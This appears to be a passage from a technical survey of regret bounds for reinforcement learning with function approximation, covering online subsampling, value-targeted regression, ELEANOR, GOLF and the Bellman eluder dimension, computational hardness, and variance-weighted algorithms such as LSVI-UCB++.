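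For ten features, $H = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and an eluder dimension of only 10, this limit exceeds the number of data points until $T$ reaches tens of billions, so until then the theory does not guarantee that the sample is smaller than the dataset. The paper suggests treating $\beta$ as a tunable parameter in practice.

The algorithm can tolerate small violations of completeness. If every backup is within $\zeta$ of some function in $\mathcal{F}$, the paper adds a term of order $\zeta HT$ to $\beta$, and the regret bound grows by $\sqrt{\dim_E H\zeta}\;T$. Because $\zeta$ is under the square root, even a small error can add a lot to the bound. With $\dim_E = H = 10$, an error of 0.0001 in values of up to 10 adds 0.1 per step, up to constants.

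### Subsampling as the data arrive

F-LSVI draws a new sample from the full dataset for every bonus, and it solves $H$ regressions on all the data before every episode. Kong, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, replace this with a buffer that the algorithm updates one point at a time. They return to dynamics that can differ between steps, so each step has its own buffer $\hat Z$. When a new point $z$ arrives, the algorithm computes its online sensitivity score,

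$$\min\left\{ \sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{(f(z)-f'(z))^2}{\min\{\lVert f-f'\rVert_{\hat Z}^2,\; T(H+1)^2\}+\beta},\; 1 \right\}.$$

The algorithm adds the new point $z$ to the buffer with probability proportional to this score and weights it by the inverse of that probability. The score is high if two functions that nearly agree on the buffer still disagree at $z$, so it measures how much information the point would add. Computing the score requires only the small buffer, not the full dataset.

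Each score depends on earlier random choices, so an inaccurate buffer could produce bad scores and become still less accurate. The proof must rule out this feedback loop. Kong and colleagues first bound the sum of the scores that the full dataset would give. They then show that this sum changes little when a reasonably accurate buffer replaces the dataset, and that sampling by these scores keeps the buffer accurate. Let $d$ now be the largest of the eluder dimension and the logarithms of the two covering numbers. With high probability, each buffer changes at most about $d^2$ times, up to logarithmic factors, and preserves all distances within a constant factor throughout the $K$ episodes.

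The learner can therefore keep its policy until one of the $H$ buffers changes. This adds little regret because the bonus at a point is now the largest difference there between any two functions in $\mathcal{F}$ whose squared distance on the buffer is at most $\beta$. Unlike the F-LSVI bonus, it is not centred on a fitted function, so it stays the same until the buffer changes, and the sum-of-widths argument still applies.

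| | F-LSVI | Online subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates | $K$ | $d^2H$ |
| Regressions on the full dataset | $HK$ | $d^2H^2$ |
| Growth of total running time with $K$ | at least $K^2$ | $K$ |

The entries for online subsampling omit logarithmic factors, and the running times assume that a regression takes time proportional to the amount of data. For $d = H = 10$ and a million episodes, F-LSVI needs ten million large regressions, while the online method needs on the order of 10,000, up to logarithmic factors. The online method still solves smaller problems at every step to compute scores and bonuses.

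Updating the policy rarely is also useful in itself. Kong and colleagues point to medical treatments and recommendation systems, where each new policy may have to pass safety tests before it is used. They also suggest, but did not test, retraining a deep Q-network, which represents values with a neural network, whenever the buffer changes instead of at fixed intervals.

Online subsampling does not improve the general regret bound, which is the F-LSVI bound with $H^3$ in place of $H^2$ because the steps no longer share data. For linear functions, a specialised analysis again removes the extra $\sqrt d$ and gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, the same as LSVI-UCB, with about $dH$ policy updates.

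Kong and colleagues also apply the buffer to an algorithm that searches the confidence set directly and needs no net over bonuses. They also apply it to exploration without rewards, where the learner first explores for about $d^4H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes, updating its policy about $d^2H$ times. It can then find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best for any reward function it receives.

*VOQL* (2022) presents a later algorithm for nonlinear classes that again uses online subsampling to build a bonus with a small net. In its analysis, however, the squared radius for the optimistic value function does not depend on the number of possible bonuses. The logarithm of the number of state-action pairs still appears in a separate parameter of the algorithm, but that parameter shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the episode number.

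## Optimism by searching the confidence set, 2014 to 2021

The bonuses in LSVI-UCB and F-LSVI require a stronger form of completeness and a union bound over every bonus the algorithm could produce. A learner can avoid both requirements by picking the member of the confidence set with the highest value at the starting state and acting greedily on it for one episode, without adding a bonus.

Optimism at this one state is enough. Take any value functions $f = (f_1, \dots, f_H)$ with $f_{H+1} = 0$, and let $\pi$ be the greedy policy for them. Write $\mathcal{B}_h f_{h+1}$ for the Bellman backup of $\max_a f_{h+1}(\cdot,a)$. The difference $f_h - \mathcal{B}_h f_{h+1}$ is the Bellman error. Unrolling the gap between $f$ and the true value of $\pi$ over the episode, as in the proof for LSVI-UCB, gives

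$$\max_a f_1(s_1,a) - V_1^{\pi}(s_1) = \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[ (f_h - \mathcal{B}_h f_{h+1})(s_h,a_h) \big].$$

If the first term is at least $V_1^\star(s_1)$, the episode's regret is at most the right-hand side. This bound holds even if the estimates at later states are too low.

### Confidence sets over models

In model-based reinforcement learning, the learner estimates the transition probabilities themselves and then plans with them. Osband and Van Roy represent states as vectors and build separate least-squares confidence sets for the mean reward and the mean next state. An error in the predicted next state matters only through its effect on later rewards. Their regret bound therefore contains a Lipschitz constant $K^\star$, the most that the optimal future value can change per unit of distance between two mean next states. Up to logarithms, the bound is

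$$\sigma_R\sqrt{\dim_K(\mathcal{R})\dim_E(\mathcal{R})\,T} + \mathbb{E}[K^\star]\,\sigma_P\sqrt{\dim_K(\mathcal{P})\dim_E(\mathcal{P})\,T},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{P}$ are the classes of reward and transition functions, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_P$ measure the noise.

This constant can be large. With finitely many states, each state is represented by a vector with a single entry of 1. Suppose there are 10,000 possible next states, half with a value of 10 and half with a value of 0. One action leads to a uniformly random state in the first half, and another leads to a uniformly random state in the second. The actions' mean next-state vectors are 0.02 apart, but their expected values differ by 10, so $K^\star$ is at least 500.

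The theorem bounds the expected regret of posterior sampling. Osband and Van Roy only outline an optimistic version of the algorithm, which they call computationally intractable even with an approximate planner for known models.

### Fitting models to next-step values

Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, remove the Lipschitz constant by judging a model on the values it predicts. Their algorithm, UCRL-VTR, assumes that a given family $\mathcal{P}$ contains the true transition model, which is the same at every step. For simplicity, they also assume that the learner knows the rewards. Let $\hat V_{h+1}^i$ be the value function the learner used in episode $i$. Before episode $k$, the loss of a model $P'$ is

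$$\sum_{i<k}\sum_{h=1}^H \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P'(\cdot\mid s_h^i,a_h^i)}\hat V_{h+1}^i(s') - \hat V_{h+1}^i(s_{h+1}^i) \Big)^2 .$$

A model is in the confidence set if the squared differences between its predicted values and those of the best-fitting model sum to at most $\beta$. The learner finds the model in this set with the highest optimal value at the starting state, computes that model's value functions backwards from step $H$, and acts greedily with respect to them. The same value functions then provide the targets for the new data.

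In the example with 10,000 states, suppose an action leads to the valuable half with unknown probability $p$. The model has to predict only $10p$. After $n$ trials, the standard error of the estimate is at most $5/\sqrt n$, however many states there are.

The learner computes $\hat V^i$ before episode $i$ and never revises the targets built from it, so their noise has mean zero given the past. This avoids the difficulty that LSVI-UCB faces, since LSVI-UCB must recompute its old targets to get the backup of its newest value estimate. A transition model predicts the expected value of any function, so targets from old value functions still help to narrow the set of models.

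The confidence set from bandits therefore applies directly, with each point consisting of a state, an action and a value function. The main term of $\beta$ is $2H^2\log(2N/\delta)$, where $N$ is the covering number of the prediction functions. This is Russo and Van Roy's formula with $\sigma^2 = H^2/4$, except for the constant inside the logarithm. The regret is at most of order $\sqrt{\dim_E\,\beta\,T}$, plus smaller terms.

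The main special case is a linear mixture, $P = \sum_{j=1}^d \theta_j P_j$, where the learner knows the component models $P_j$ but not the weights $\theta_j$. In a linear MDP, the learner instead knows the features that weight the components, but not the components. For a linear mixture, the predicted value is $\theta^\top x$, where $x_j$ is the expected next-step value under $P_j$. Both $\dim_E$ and $\log N$ are of order $d$, so the regret is of order $d\sqrt{H^3K} = dH\sqrt T$. (The abstract gives $d\sqrt{H^3T}$, which is larger than the bound in the paper's corollary by a factor of $\sqrt H$.) Ayoub and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $H\sqrt{dK}$, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$.

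Linear mixtures don't need the search. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) presents UCRL-VTR as value iteration with an elliptical bonus on the vector $x$:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + x^\top\hat\theta_h + \sqrt\beta\,\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}x},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the regularised Gram matrix of past vectors $x$. The bonus does no harm here because the expected value of any function, linear or not, is linear in $\theta$. But the learner must compute $d$ expectations over next states for every state and action it evaluates.

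Ayoub and colleagues tested UCRL-VTR on RiverSwim, a chain of states with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. The learner can always move left, but its attempts to move right often leave it in place. On chains of three to five states, UCRL-VTR had lower regret than an optimistic algorithm that fits next-state frequencies. For the other algorithms, 100,000 episodes were barely enough to learn a good policy. When random exploration replaced optimism, fitting to values worked worse than fitting to frequencies. The game-playing program MuZero also trains its model to predict values and does well without optimism, so some environments evidently don't require deliberate exploration.

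### ELEANOR: one linear function for all states

A learner can also search over value functions directly, without a transition model. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) does this for linear functions $w^\top\phi(s,a)$. The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance between the Bellman backup of a linear function and the linear function nearest to that backup. If it is zero, the backup of every linear function is linear, a property called linear completeness. Every linear MDP has this property, but not every problem with this property is a linear MDP.

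Bonuses can fail under this weaker assumption. Suppose step 2 has three states, each with a single action, and their features are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. At step 1, a risky action leads to the first or second state with equal probability, and a safe action leads to the third. Both actions have features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and no reward. The backup of any linear function $w^\top\phi$ is $(w_1+w_2)/2$ for both actions, so linear completeness holds.

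If we add an elliptical bonus at step 2, using the Gram matrix with diagonal entries 101 and 5 from the earlier bandit example, the expected bonus is $0.27\sqrt\beta$ after the risky action and $0.23\sqrt\beta$ after the safe one. The two actions have identical features, so no function of the features can fit both values. Over many steps, such errors can grow exponentially in the worst case.

Zanette and colleagues' algorithm, ELEANOR, keeps every estimate linear. Before each episode it chooses a vector $\xi_h$ for every step and solves

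$$\max_{\xi_1,\dots,\xi_H}\; \max_a\, \phi(s_1,a)^\top \bar w_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar w_h = \hat w_h + \xi_h, \quad \xi_h^\top\Lambda_h\xi_h \le \beta,$$

where $\hat w_h$ is the ridge regression fit to the targets $r_h^i + \max_{a'}\phi(s_{h+1}^i,a')^\top\bar w_{h+1}$. A further constraint keeps the values $\phi^\top\bar w_h$ within the allowed range at all states and actions. It replaces the cap in LSVI-UCB, which would also break linearity.

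Choosing the best $\xi_h$ separately at each state and action gives the elliptical bonus, whereas ELEANOR must use the same $\xi_h$ everywhere. If two states have features $\phi$ and $-\phi$, raising the estimate at one lowers it at the other, so the learner can't be optimistic at both. The regret argument only requires optimism at the starting state, which ELEANOR provides. When $H = 1$, this difference disappears and ELEANOR reduces to LinUCB.

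The regression targets still depend on the data, so the proof needs a union bound over next-step value functions. But each function now has the form $\max_a w^\top\phi(s,a)$, with $d$ parameters and no matrix. The logarithm of the covering number therefore falls from order $d^2$ to order $d$, the same order as the self-normalised bound for a fixed target. Dropping the matrix while keeping the same net scale would reduce the bonus multiplier in the earlier LSVI-UCB example, where $d = H = 10$, from about 1,170 to about 460.

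When values are at most 1 and step $h$ has $d_h$ features, ELEANOR's regret is of order $\sum_h d_h\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this order under these assumptions. When rewards are at most 1 per step and every step has $d$ features, the bound becomes $\sqrt{d^2H^3T}$, compared with $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ for LSVI-UCB.

If the inherent Bellman error $\mathcal{I}$ is positive, the learner must know it and enlarge the radius, and the regret grows by order $\sum_h\sqrt{d_h}\,\mathcal{I}K$. With values at most 1, ten steps, ten features per step and $\mathcal{I} = 0.001$, this adds about 0.03 per episode, up to constants and logarithms.

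### GOLF: a confidence set from squared Bellman errors

Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, extend ELEANOR to any function class. They call their algorithm GOLF, for "global optimism based on local fitting". The class $\mathcal{F}$ now consists of sequences $f = (f_1,\dots,f_H)$, with one function for each step. They scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1, and every episode starts in the same state $s_1$. The confidence set initially contains all of $\mathcal{F}$. In each episode $k$, the learner does the following:

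1. It finds the $f^k$ in the confidence set with the highest value of $\max_a f_1(s_1,a)$.
2. It plays one episode greedily with respect to $f^k$ and stores the state, action, reward and next state at every step.
3. It rebuilds the confidence set from all the data, keeping each $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ that satisfies, at every step $h$,

$$L_h(f_h,f_{h+1}) \;\le\; \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}_h} L_h(g,f_{h+1}) + \beta, \qquad L_h(g,f_{h+1}) = \sum_{i\le k}\Big( g(s_h^i,a_h^i) - r_h^i - \max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i,a') \Big)^2 .$$

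Here $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of candidate functions for step $h$. GOLF keeps every function whose loss is within $\beta$ of the smallest, while least-squares value iteration would keep only the function $f_h$ with the smallest loss.

The loss alone would be a poor test, because its expected value at each data point is the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads to a state worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true values at the two steps have an average squared error of 0.25, since the target is 0 or 1 and the prediction is 0.5. A wrong candidate that assigns 0.5 to both next states has no error at all at this step. Subtracting the smallest loss for the same targets removes the variance. This works only if $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains the backup of $f_{h+1}$, which is completeness. (The paper also allows a second class $\mathcal{G}$,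 larger than $\mathcal{F}$, to supply these fits.)

The proof first fixes $f$, so the $f_{h+1}$ in the targets doesn't depend on the data. The expected difference in loss between $f_h$ and $\mathcal{B}_hf_{h+1}$ then equals the squared Bellman error. The variance of this difference is at most 36 times its expected value, so Freedman's inequality gives a tight bound on the sum of the differences. A union bound over a net for $\mathcal{F}$ extends this to all candidates, including whichever $f^k$ the learner picks.

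The proof needs no net for bonuses because every value function that GOLF uses is a member of $\mathcal{F}$. For the same reason, completeness has to hold only for members of $\mathcal{F}$, while F-LSVI needs it for every function of the next state. The result is

$$\beta = c\,\log\frac{N(\mathcal{F},1/K)\,KH}{\delta}$$

for a constant $c$. With high probability, the optimal value function $Q^\star$ stays in the confidence set, so the learner is optimistic at $s_1$. Also with high probability, the squared Bellman errors of $f^k$ on the data from earlier episodes sum to at most order $\beta$ at each step.

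### The Bellman eluder dimension

The regret depends on the Bellman errors of $f^k$ in episode $k$, but the confidence set limits those errors only on earlier data. The eluder dimension limits how often two functions that nearly agree on earlier points can differ substantially at a new one. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi adapt it by replacing the differences between functions with Bellman errors, and the single points with averages over distributions of states and actions.

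A distribution $\nu$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ if some Bellman error $g = f_h - \mathcal{B}_hf_{h+1}$ satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}g\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \quad\text{but}\quad |\mathbb{E}_\nu g| > \varepsilon .$$

The Bellman eluder dimension is the maximum, over steps $h$, of the length of the longest sequence of distributions such that, for some $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$, each is $\varepsilon'$-independent of its predecessors. The distributions are either point masses on single state-action pairs or those produced by greedy policies for members of $\mathcal{F}$, and the theorem uses the family with the smaller dimension.

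Under completeness, the Bellman eluder dimension is never larger than the ordinary eluder dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, because $f_h$ and $\mathcal{B}_hf_{h+1}$ are then both candidates for step $h$. It can be much smaller, as in a bandit with $m$ actions in which every reward is 0. The class contains the zero function and $m$ others, where function $i$ equals 2 at action $i$ and 1 elsewhere. The ordinary eluder dimension is at least $m-1$, because the functions still differ from one another at untried actions. But every wrong function predicts at least 1 everywhere, so without noise a single trial of any action rules them all out. The Bellman eluder dimension is at most 5 for every $m$.

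A counting argument like Russo and Van Roy's then bounds the sum of the Bellman errors at each step by order $\sqrt{d_{BE}\,\beta K}$, where $d_{BE}$ is the Bellman eluder dimension at scale $1/\sqrt K$. Summing over $H$ steps gives a regret of order $H\sqrt{d_{BE}\,\beta K}$. For rewards of up to 1 per step, this becomes

$$\sqrt{d_{BE}\cdot\log N(\mathcal{F})\cdot H^3T},$$

up to logarithms. The bound for online subsampling, which also allows different dynamics at every step, is larger by a factor of at least $\sqrt{\dim_E\cdot\log N(\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A})}$. If both of those quantities are 100, GOLF's guarantee needs 10,000 times fewer episodes for the same average regret.

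For linear functions, the comparison is as follows, up to constants and logarithms:

| | What the net covers | Logarithm of the net's size | Regret | How the learner plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | linear functions with bonuses | $d^2$ | $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ | $H$ regressions |
| ELEANOR | linear functions | $d$ | $\sqrt{d^2H^3T}$ | joint search over $H$ steps |
| GOLF | linear functions | $d$ | $\sqrt{d^2H^3T}$ | joint search over $H$ steps |
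| UCRL-VTR, linear mixtures | mixture weights | $d$ | $\sqrt{d^2H^2T}$ | search over models, or a bonus |

UCRL-VTR's smaller power of $H$ comes from assuming the same dynamics at every step.

A related algorithm, OLIVE, does not require completeness. Jiang and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi analyse it with the new dimension. OLIVE discards functions whose average Bellman error is large. Positive and negative noise cancel in an average, so there is no variance to subtract. But OLIVE needs on the order of $H^3d_{BE}^2\log N(\mathcal{F})/\epsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, while GOLF needs $H^2d_{BE}\log N(\mathcal{F})/\epsilon^2$. For $d_{BE} = H = 10$, OLIVE needs 100 times as many episodes as GOLF. OLIVE also has no sublinear regret bound.

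### The cost of the search

All these regret bounds are stated in terms of the number of episodes and don't include computing time. A class with ten parameters and 100 possible values for each has $10^{20}$ members. The logarithm of that number, which determines $\beta$, is only about 46, but a learner that searches the class by enumeration must check all $10^{20}$ members.

The search has to choose the value functions for all $H$ steps together, whereas value iteration computes them one at a time. The best choice of $f_H$ depends on how it affects the value at $s_1$, through $H-1$ further regressions, each with a maximum over actions in its targets. Even for linear functions, the problem is nonconvex, so a local search can stop at a solution that isn't optimistic. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi write that GOLF's planning step has no efficient solution in general, and that OLIVE's is NP-hard in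 the worst case. Ayoub and colleagues likewise call optimistic planning over a general class of models intractable. A 2026 survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises treating such sample bounds as information-theoretic targets and assessing the computation separately.

Under linear completeness, it is still unknown whether a learner can in general achieve both a polynomial number of episodes and polynomial running time. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, describe this as an apparent gap between statistical and computational complexity. Efficient algorithms exist for several special cases. One algorithm, from Zanette and colleagues later in 2020, assumes that for each feature direction there is a policy that reaches it.

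Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, returned to bonuses and constructed ones whose Bellman backup is linear. This avoids the failure in the example with risky and safe actions. With $A$ actions, their algorithm needs $(HdA/\epsilon)^{O(A)}$ episodes and a similar amount of time, which is polynomial for a fixed number of actions but grows very quickly with $A$. For $H = d = A = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, an exponent of exactly $A$ would give $10^{40}$ episodes.

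Mhammedi and colleagues allow any number of actions, random rewards and random starting states, but require deterministic transitions. Their algorithm works forward from step 1, without bonuses or a search of the confidence set. At each step, it looks for policies that reach new feature directions, and it can find at most $d$ of them. Because the transitions are deterministic, the regressions in this search have no noise, so least squares is exact wherever the data span the features, and errors do not build up from step to step.

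The learner then estimates the reward parameters by ridge regression and plans with the estimated rewards. It only has to find the action that maximises a linear function in a given state, which is easy when there are few enough actions to list. An earlier algorithm for deterministic transitions had to optimise over all states and actions at once. The newer algorithm's guarantee is for finding a near-optimal policy and does not bound regret during learning.

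Adding functions to a class can destroy completeness, because the class must then also contain the backups of the new functions. Chen and Jiang made this point in 2019, and *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) repeats it. That paper instead assumes that the value function of every policy is linear, and gives an efficient algorithm for deterministic dynamics. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) proves that finding a near-optimal policy can be NP-hard when only the policies in a given set have linear value functions. That result does not cover linear completeness, for which Mhammedi and colleagues leave open the case of random transitions and many actions.

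## Smaller bonuses through variance weighting and rare updates

LSVI-UCB's regret bound for linear MDPs is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, up to logarithms. No algorithm can guarantee less than order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, so the bound is too large by a factor of up to $\sqrt{dH}$. For $d = 100$ and $H = 10$, this factor is about 32. Because average regret falls as $1/\sqrt K$, LSVI-UCB then needs 1,000 times as many episodes to guarantee the same average regret as an algorithm that matches the lower bound. ELEANOR, which needs a joint search, attains the right power of $d$ but is still off by a factor of $\sqrt H$. The lower bound that matches ELEANOR's regret applies to problems whose first step has as many features as all later steps combined. Later algorithms close the gap and keep the simple bonus.

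*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, 2020) proves the lower bound. Its hard example is a chain of $H$ states in which an action $a$ is a list of $d-1$ signs. With probability $1/H + \mu_h^\top a$, the action leads to an absorbing state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. Otherwise it leads to the next state of the chain, with no reward. The entries of $\mu_h$ all have the same small magnitude, but their signs are unknown and differ from step to step.

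Each step is therefore a separate linear bandit. Leaving the chain early is worth about $H$ and happens with probability about $1/H$, so the outcome of a step has a standard deviation of order $\sqrt H$. A linear bandit with this noise has regret of order $d\sqrt{HK}$, so the total over $H$ bandits is of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$. A version of the example is also a linear MDP, as Hu, Chen and Huang (2022) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, so the same bound applies there.

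### Total variance along an episode

LSVI-UCB's bonus multiplier is proportional to $H$ because next-step values can be as large as $H$. In the chain, the noise at a typical step is only of order $\sqrt H$, and something similar holds in every problem. Suppose the rewards are known functions of the state and action, and let $G$ be the total reward of an episode under a fixed policy $\pi$. Then

$$G - V_1^\pi(s_1) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big( V_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)} V_{h+1}^\pi(s') \Big).$$

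Each term on the right has mean zero given the past, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of $G$. Since $G$ lies between 0 and $H$, this total is at most $H^2/4$. One step can account for nearly all of it, but the $H$ steps can't all have variances that large. For example, if a coin toss at step 1 decides whether every later step gives a reward of 1 or 0, the variance at step 1 is about $H^2/4$ and the variance at every later step is zero.

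A bonus benefits from this only if it scales with the standard deviation. Bernstein's inequality provides such a bonus. The average of $n$ independent draws with variance $\sigma^2$, none further than $R$ from the mean, has an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2R\log(2/\delta)}{3n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The range $R$ matters only in the term that falls as $1/n$. For 10,000 draws between 0 and 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.30, compared with 1.36 from Hoeffding's inequality.

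Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, designed bonuses of this kind for problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Let $v_i$ be the variance at the $i$-th step the learner takes, and $n_i$ the number of earlier visits to the same state and action. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_{i=1}^T \sqrt{\frac{v_i}{n_i}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^T v_i}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^T \frac{1}{n_i}} .$$

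The variances sum to order $H^2K = HT$, and the reciprocal counts sum to order $SA\log T$. The regret is therefore of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate when the dynamics are the same at every step.

For their algorithm, UCBVI, *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) proves a bound with explicit constants,

$$24eL\sqrt{HSAT} + 616\,e\,H^2S^2A\,L^2 + 4e\sqrt{H^2TL},$$

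where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. With ten states, ten actions and $H = 10$, the bound exceeds the trivial value $T$ for the first 79 billion steps even if $L$ is only 20. Most of that comes from the middle term.

### Weighting the regression

Linear models need a version of Bernstein's inequality for vectors. Zhou and colleagues prove one for noise with variance at most $\sigma^2$ and magnitude at most $R$. For feature vectors of length at most 1, the accumulated noise contributes at most

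$$8\sigma\sqrt{d\log\Big(1+\frac{t}{\lambda d}\Big)\log\frac{4t^2}{\delta}} + 4R\log\frac{4t^2}{\delta}$$

to the radius $\sqrt\beta$. This is of order $\sigma\sqrt d + R$, while the self-normalised inequality gives $R\sqrt d$. For $d = 100$, $R = 10$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{10}$, these expressions are about 42 and 100. The constants reverse the comparison at practical sizes, however. With 100 features, 10,000 rounds, $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the range term alone is $91R$, and the entire contribution in the self-normalised inequality is only $22R$.

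A smaller radius is still not enough, because the noise differs from one observation to the next and ordinary least squares treats all observations alike. Zhou and colleagues therefore use weighted ridge regression,

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \Big\{ \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 + \sum_i \frac{(w^\top\phi_i - y_i)^2}{\bar\sigma_i^2} \Big\}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i \frac{\phi_i\phi_i^\top}{\bar\sigma_i^2},$$

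where $\bar\sigma_i^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of $y_i$. Suppose a learner estimates one number from 10 observations with variance 1 and 90 with variance 100. The plain average has a standard error of 0.95, and the weighted one 0.30. Even discarding the 90 noisy observations would be far better than averaging them in equally.

After division by $\bar\sigma_i$, the noise has a variance of at most 1, so $\sqrt\beta$ is of order $\sqrt d$ provided that the range term stays small. In a bandit where the learner finds out the variance $\sigma_t^2$ at the end of each round, Zhou and colleagues use $\bar\sigma_t = \max\{\sigma_t, R/\sqrt d\}$, so no scaled noise term exceeds $\sqrt d$. The regret is then of order

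$$R\sqrt{dT} + d\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \sigma_t^2},$$

compared with $Rd\sqrt T$ without weights. If $d = 100$ and every $\sigma_t$ is a tenth of $R$, this is a fivefold saving, leaving aside logarithms.

In value iteration, the learner has to estimate the variances. The variance of a next-step value is $\mathbb{E}V^2 - (\mathbb{E}V)^2$, and in both linear mixtures and linear MDPs each expectation is linear in known features, so a second regression with squared values as targets can estimate $\mathbb{E}V^2$. For linear mixtures, using these variance estimates turns UCRL-VTR into UCRL-VTR+, whose regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when $d \ge H$ and $T$ is large.

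Hu and colleagues drop the condition $d \ge H$. In their version of the inequality, $R$ only has to bound the noise multiplied by the smaller of 1 and the elliptical factor $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$. The elliptical potential lemma implies that this factor is rarely large, and the learner can raise $\bar\sigma_i$ when it is.

### Splitting the value estimate

Variance weighting saves the factor of $\sqrt H$. In linear MDPs, the factor of $\sqrt d$ from the net over bonus matrices remains. He, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, remove this factor with an algorithm called LSVI-UCB++. Its analysis splits the estimated next-step value in two, as Azar and colleagues had done for finite problems:

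$$\hat V_{h+1} = V_{h+1}^\star + \big(\hat V_{h+1} - V_{h+1}^\star\big).$$

The optimal value $V_{h+1}^\star$ is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the data. Its noise has mean zero given the past, so the proof needs no net for it, and it contributes only order $\sqrt d$ to the radius of the weighted regression. The remainder does depend on the data and needs a net. But it lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most

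$$\mathbb{E}\big(\hat V_{h+1}-V_{h+1}^\star\big)^2 \;\le\; H\,\mathbb{E}\big(\hat V_{h+1}-V_{h+1}^\star\big),$$

which shrinks as the estimate improves.

The weights turn this small variance into a small radius. If the net has $N$ members and the remainder has variance $v$ after weighting, the union bound adds a term of order $\sqrt{v\,d\log N}$ to the radius. The learner therefore sets $\bar\sigma_i^2$ to at least $\log N$ times the variance of the remainder, so that $v \le 1/\log N$ and the term is again of order $\sqrt d$. Early estimates are still far from the truth, so early observations get little weight. Later, the variance of $V^\star$ determines the weights.

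Since the learner does not know $V^\star$, it also computes a pessimistic estimate $\check V$ by subtracting a bonus where $\hat V$ adds one. With high probability, $\check V \le V^\star \le \hat V$, so the learner can safely use $\hat V - \check V$ in place of $\hat V - V^\star$. The pessimistic estimate still uses a large multiplier, of order $\sqrt{d^3H^2}$, which is acceptable because $\check V$ affects only the weights.

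By the total-variance argument, the $\bar\sigma^2$ along all $K$ episodes add up to order $H^2K$, plus terms that matter less for large $K$. The sum of the bonuses is then of order

$$\sqrt\beta\,\sqrt{dH\sum_{k,h}\bar\sigma_{k,h}^2} \;\approx\; \sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{dH\cdot H^2K} \;=\; d\sqrt{H^3K}.$$

(He and colleagues' pseudocode never lets $\bar\sigma$ fall below $H$. The stated rate requires a lower limit of $\sqrt H$ instead.)

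### Estimates that only decrease

The learner sets an observation's weight when it makes the observation, before it sees the next state. It can't revise the weight afterwards, because a weight that depended on the outcome would give the scaled noise a nonzero mean. Yet every later regression reuses the observation with a newer $\hat V$ in the target, so the weight chosen in episode $k$ must be large enough for the remainder in every later episode. This is guaranteed if $\hat V$ never increases at any state.

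Ordinary optimistic estimates can increase. For example, if a bandit action has a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ and its first four rewards are 0, its optimistic estimate is $0 + 1/2 = 0.5$. A reward of 1 on the fifth trial raises the estimate to $0.2 + 1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.65$.

LSVI-UCB++ prevents such increases by taking the minimum of the new estimate and all earlier ones. Each estimate is at least the optimal value, so their minimum is too. But describing a minimum of $\ell$ estimates takes $\ell$ vectors and $\ell$ matrices, so the logarithm of the covering number grows to order $\ell d^2$. If every episode added a new estimate, $\ell$ would reach $K$ and the bonus would be too large to be useful.

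The learner therefore updates its estimates only when the determinant of some step's Gram matrix has doubled since the last update. Each determinant can double only $O(d\log K)$ times, so there are $O(dH)$ updates over $H$ steps, up to logarithms. For $d = H = 10$ and $\lambda = 1/H^2$, a million episodes contain at most about 2,000 updates. Limiting the updates in this way makes $\log N$ of order $d^3H$, the factor that the weights have to offset.

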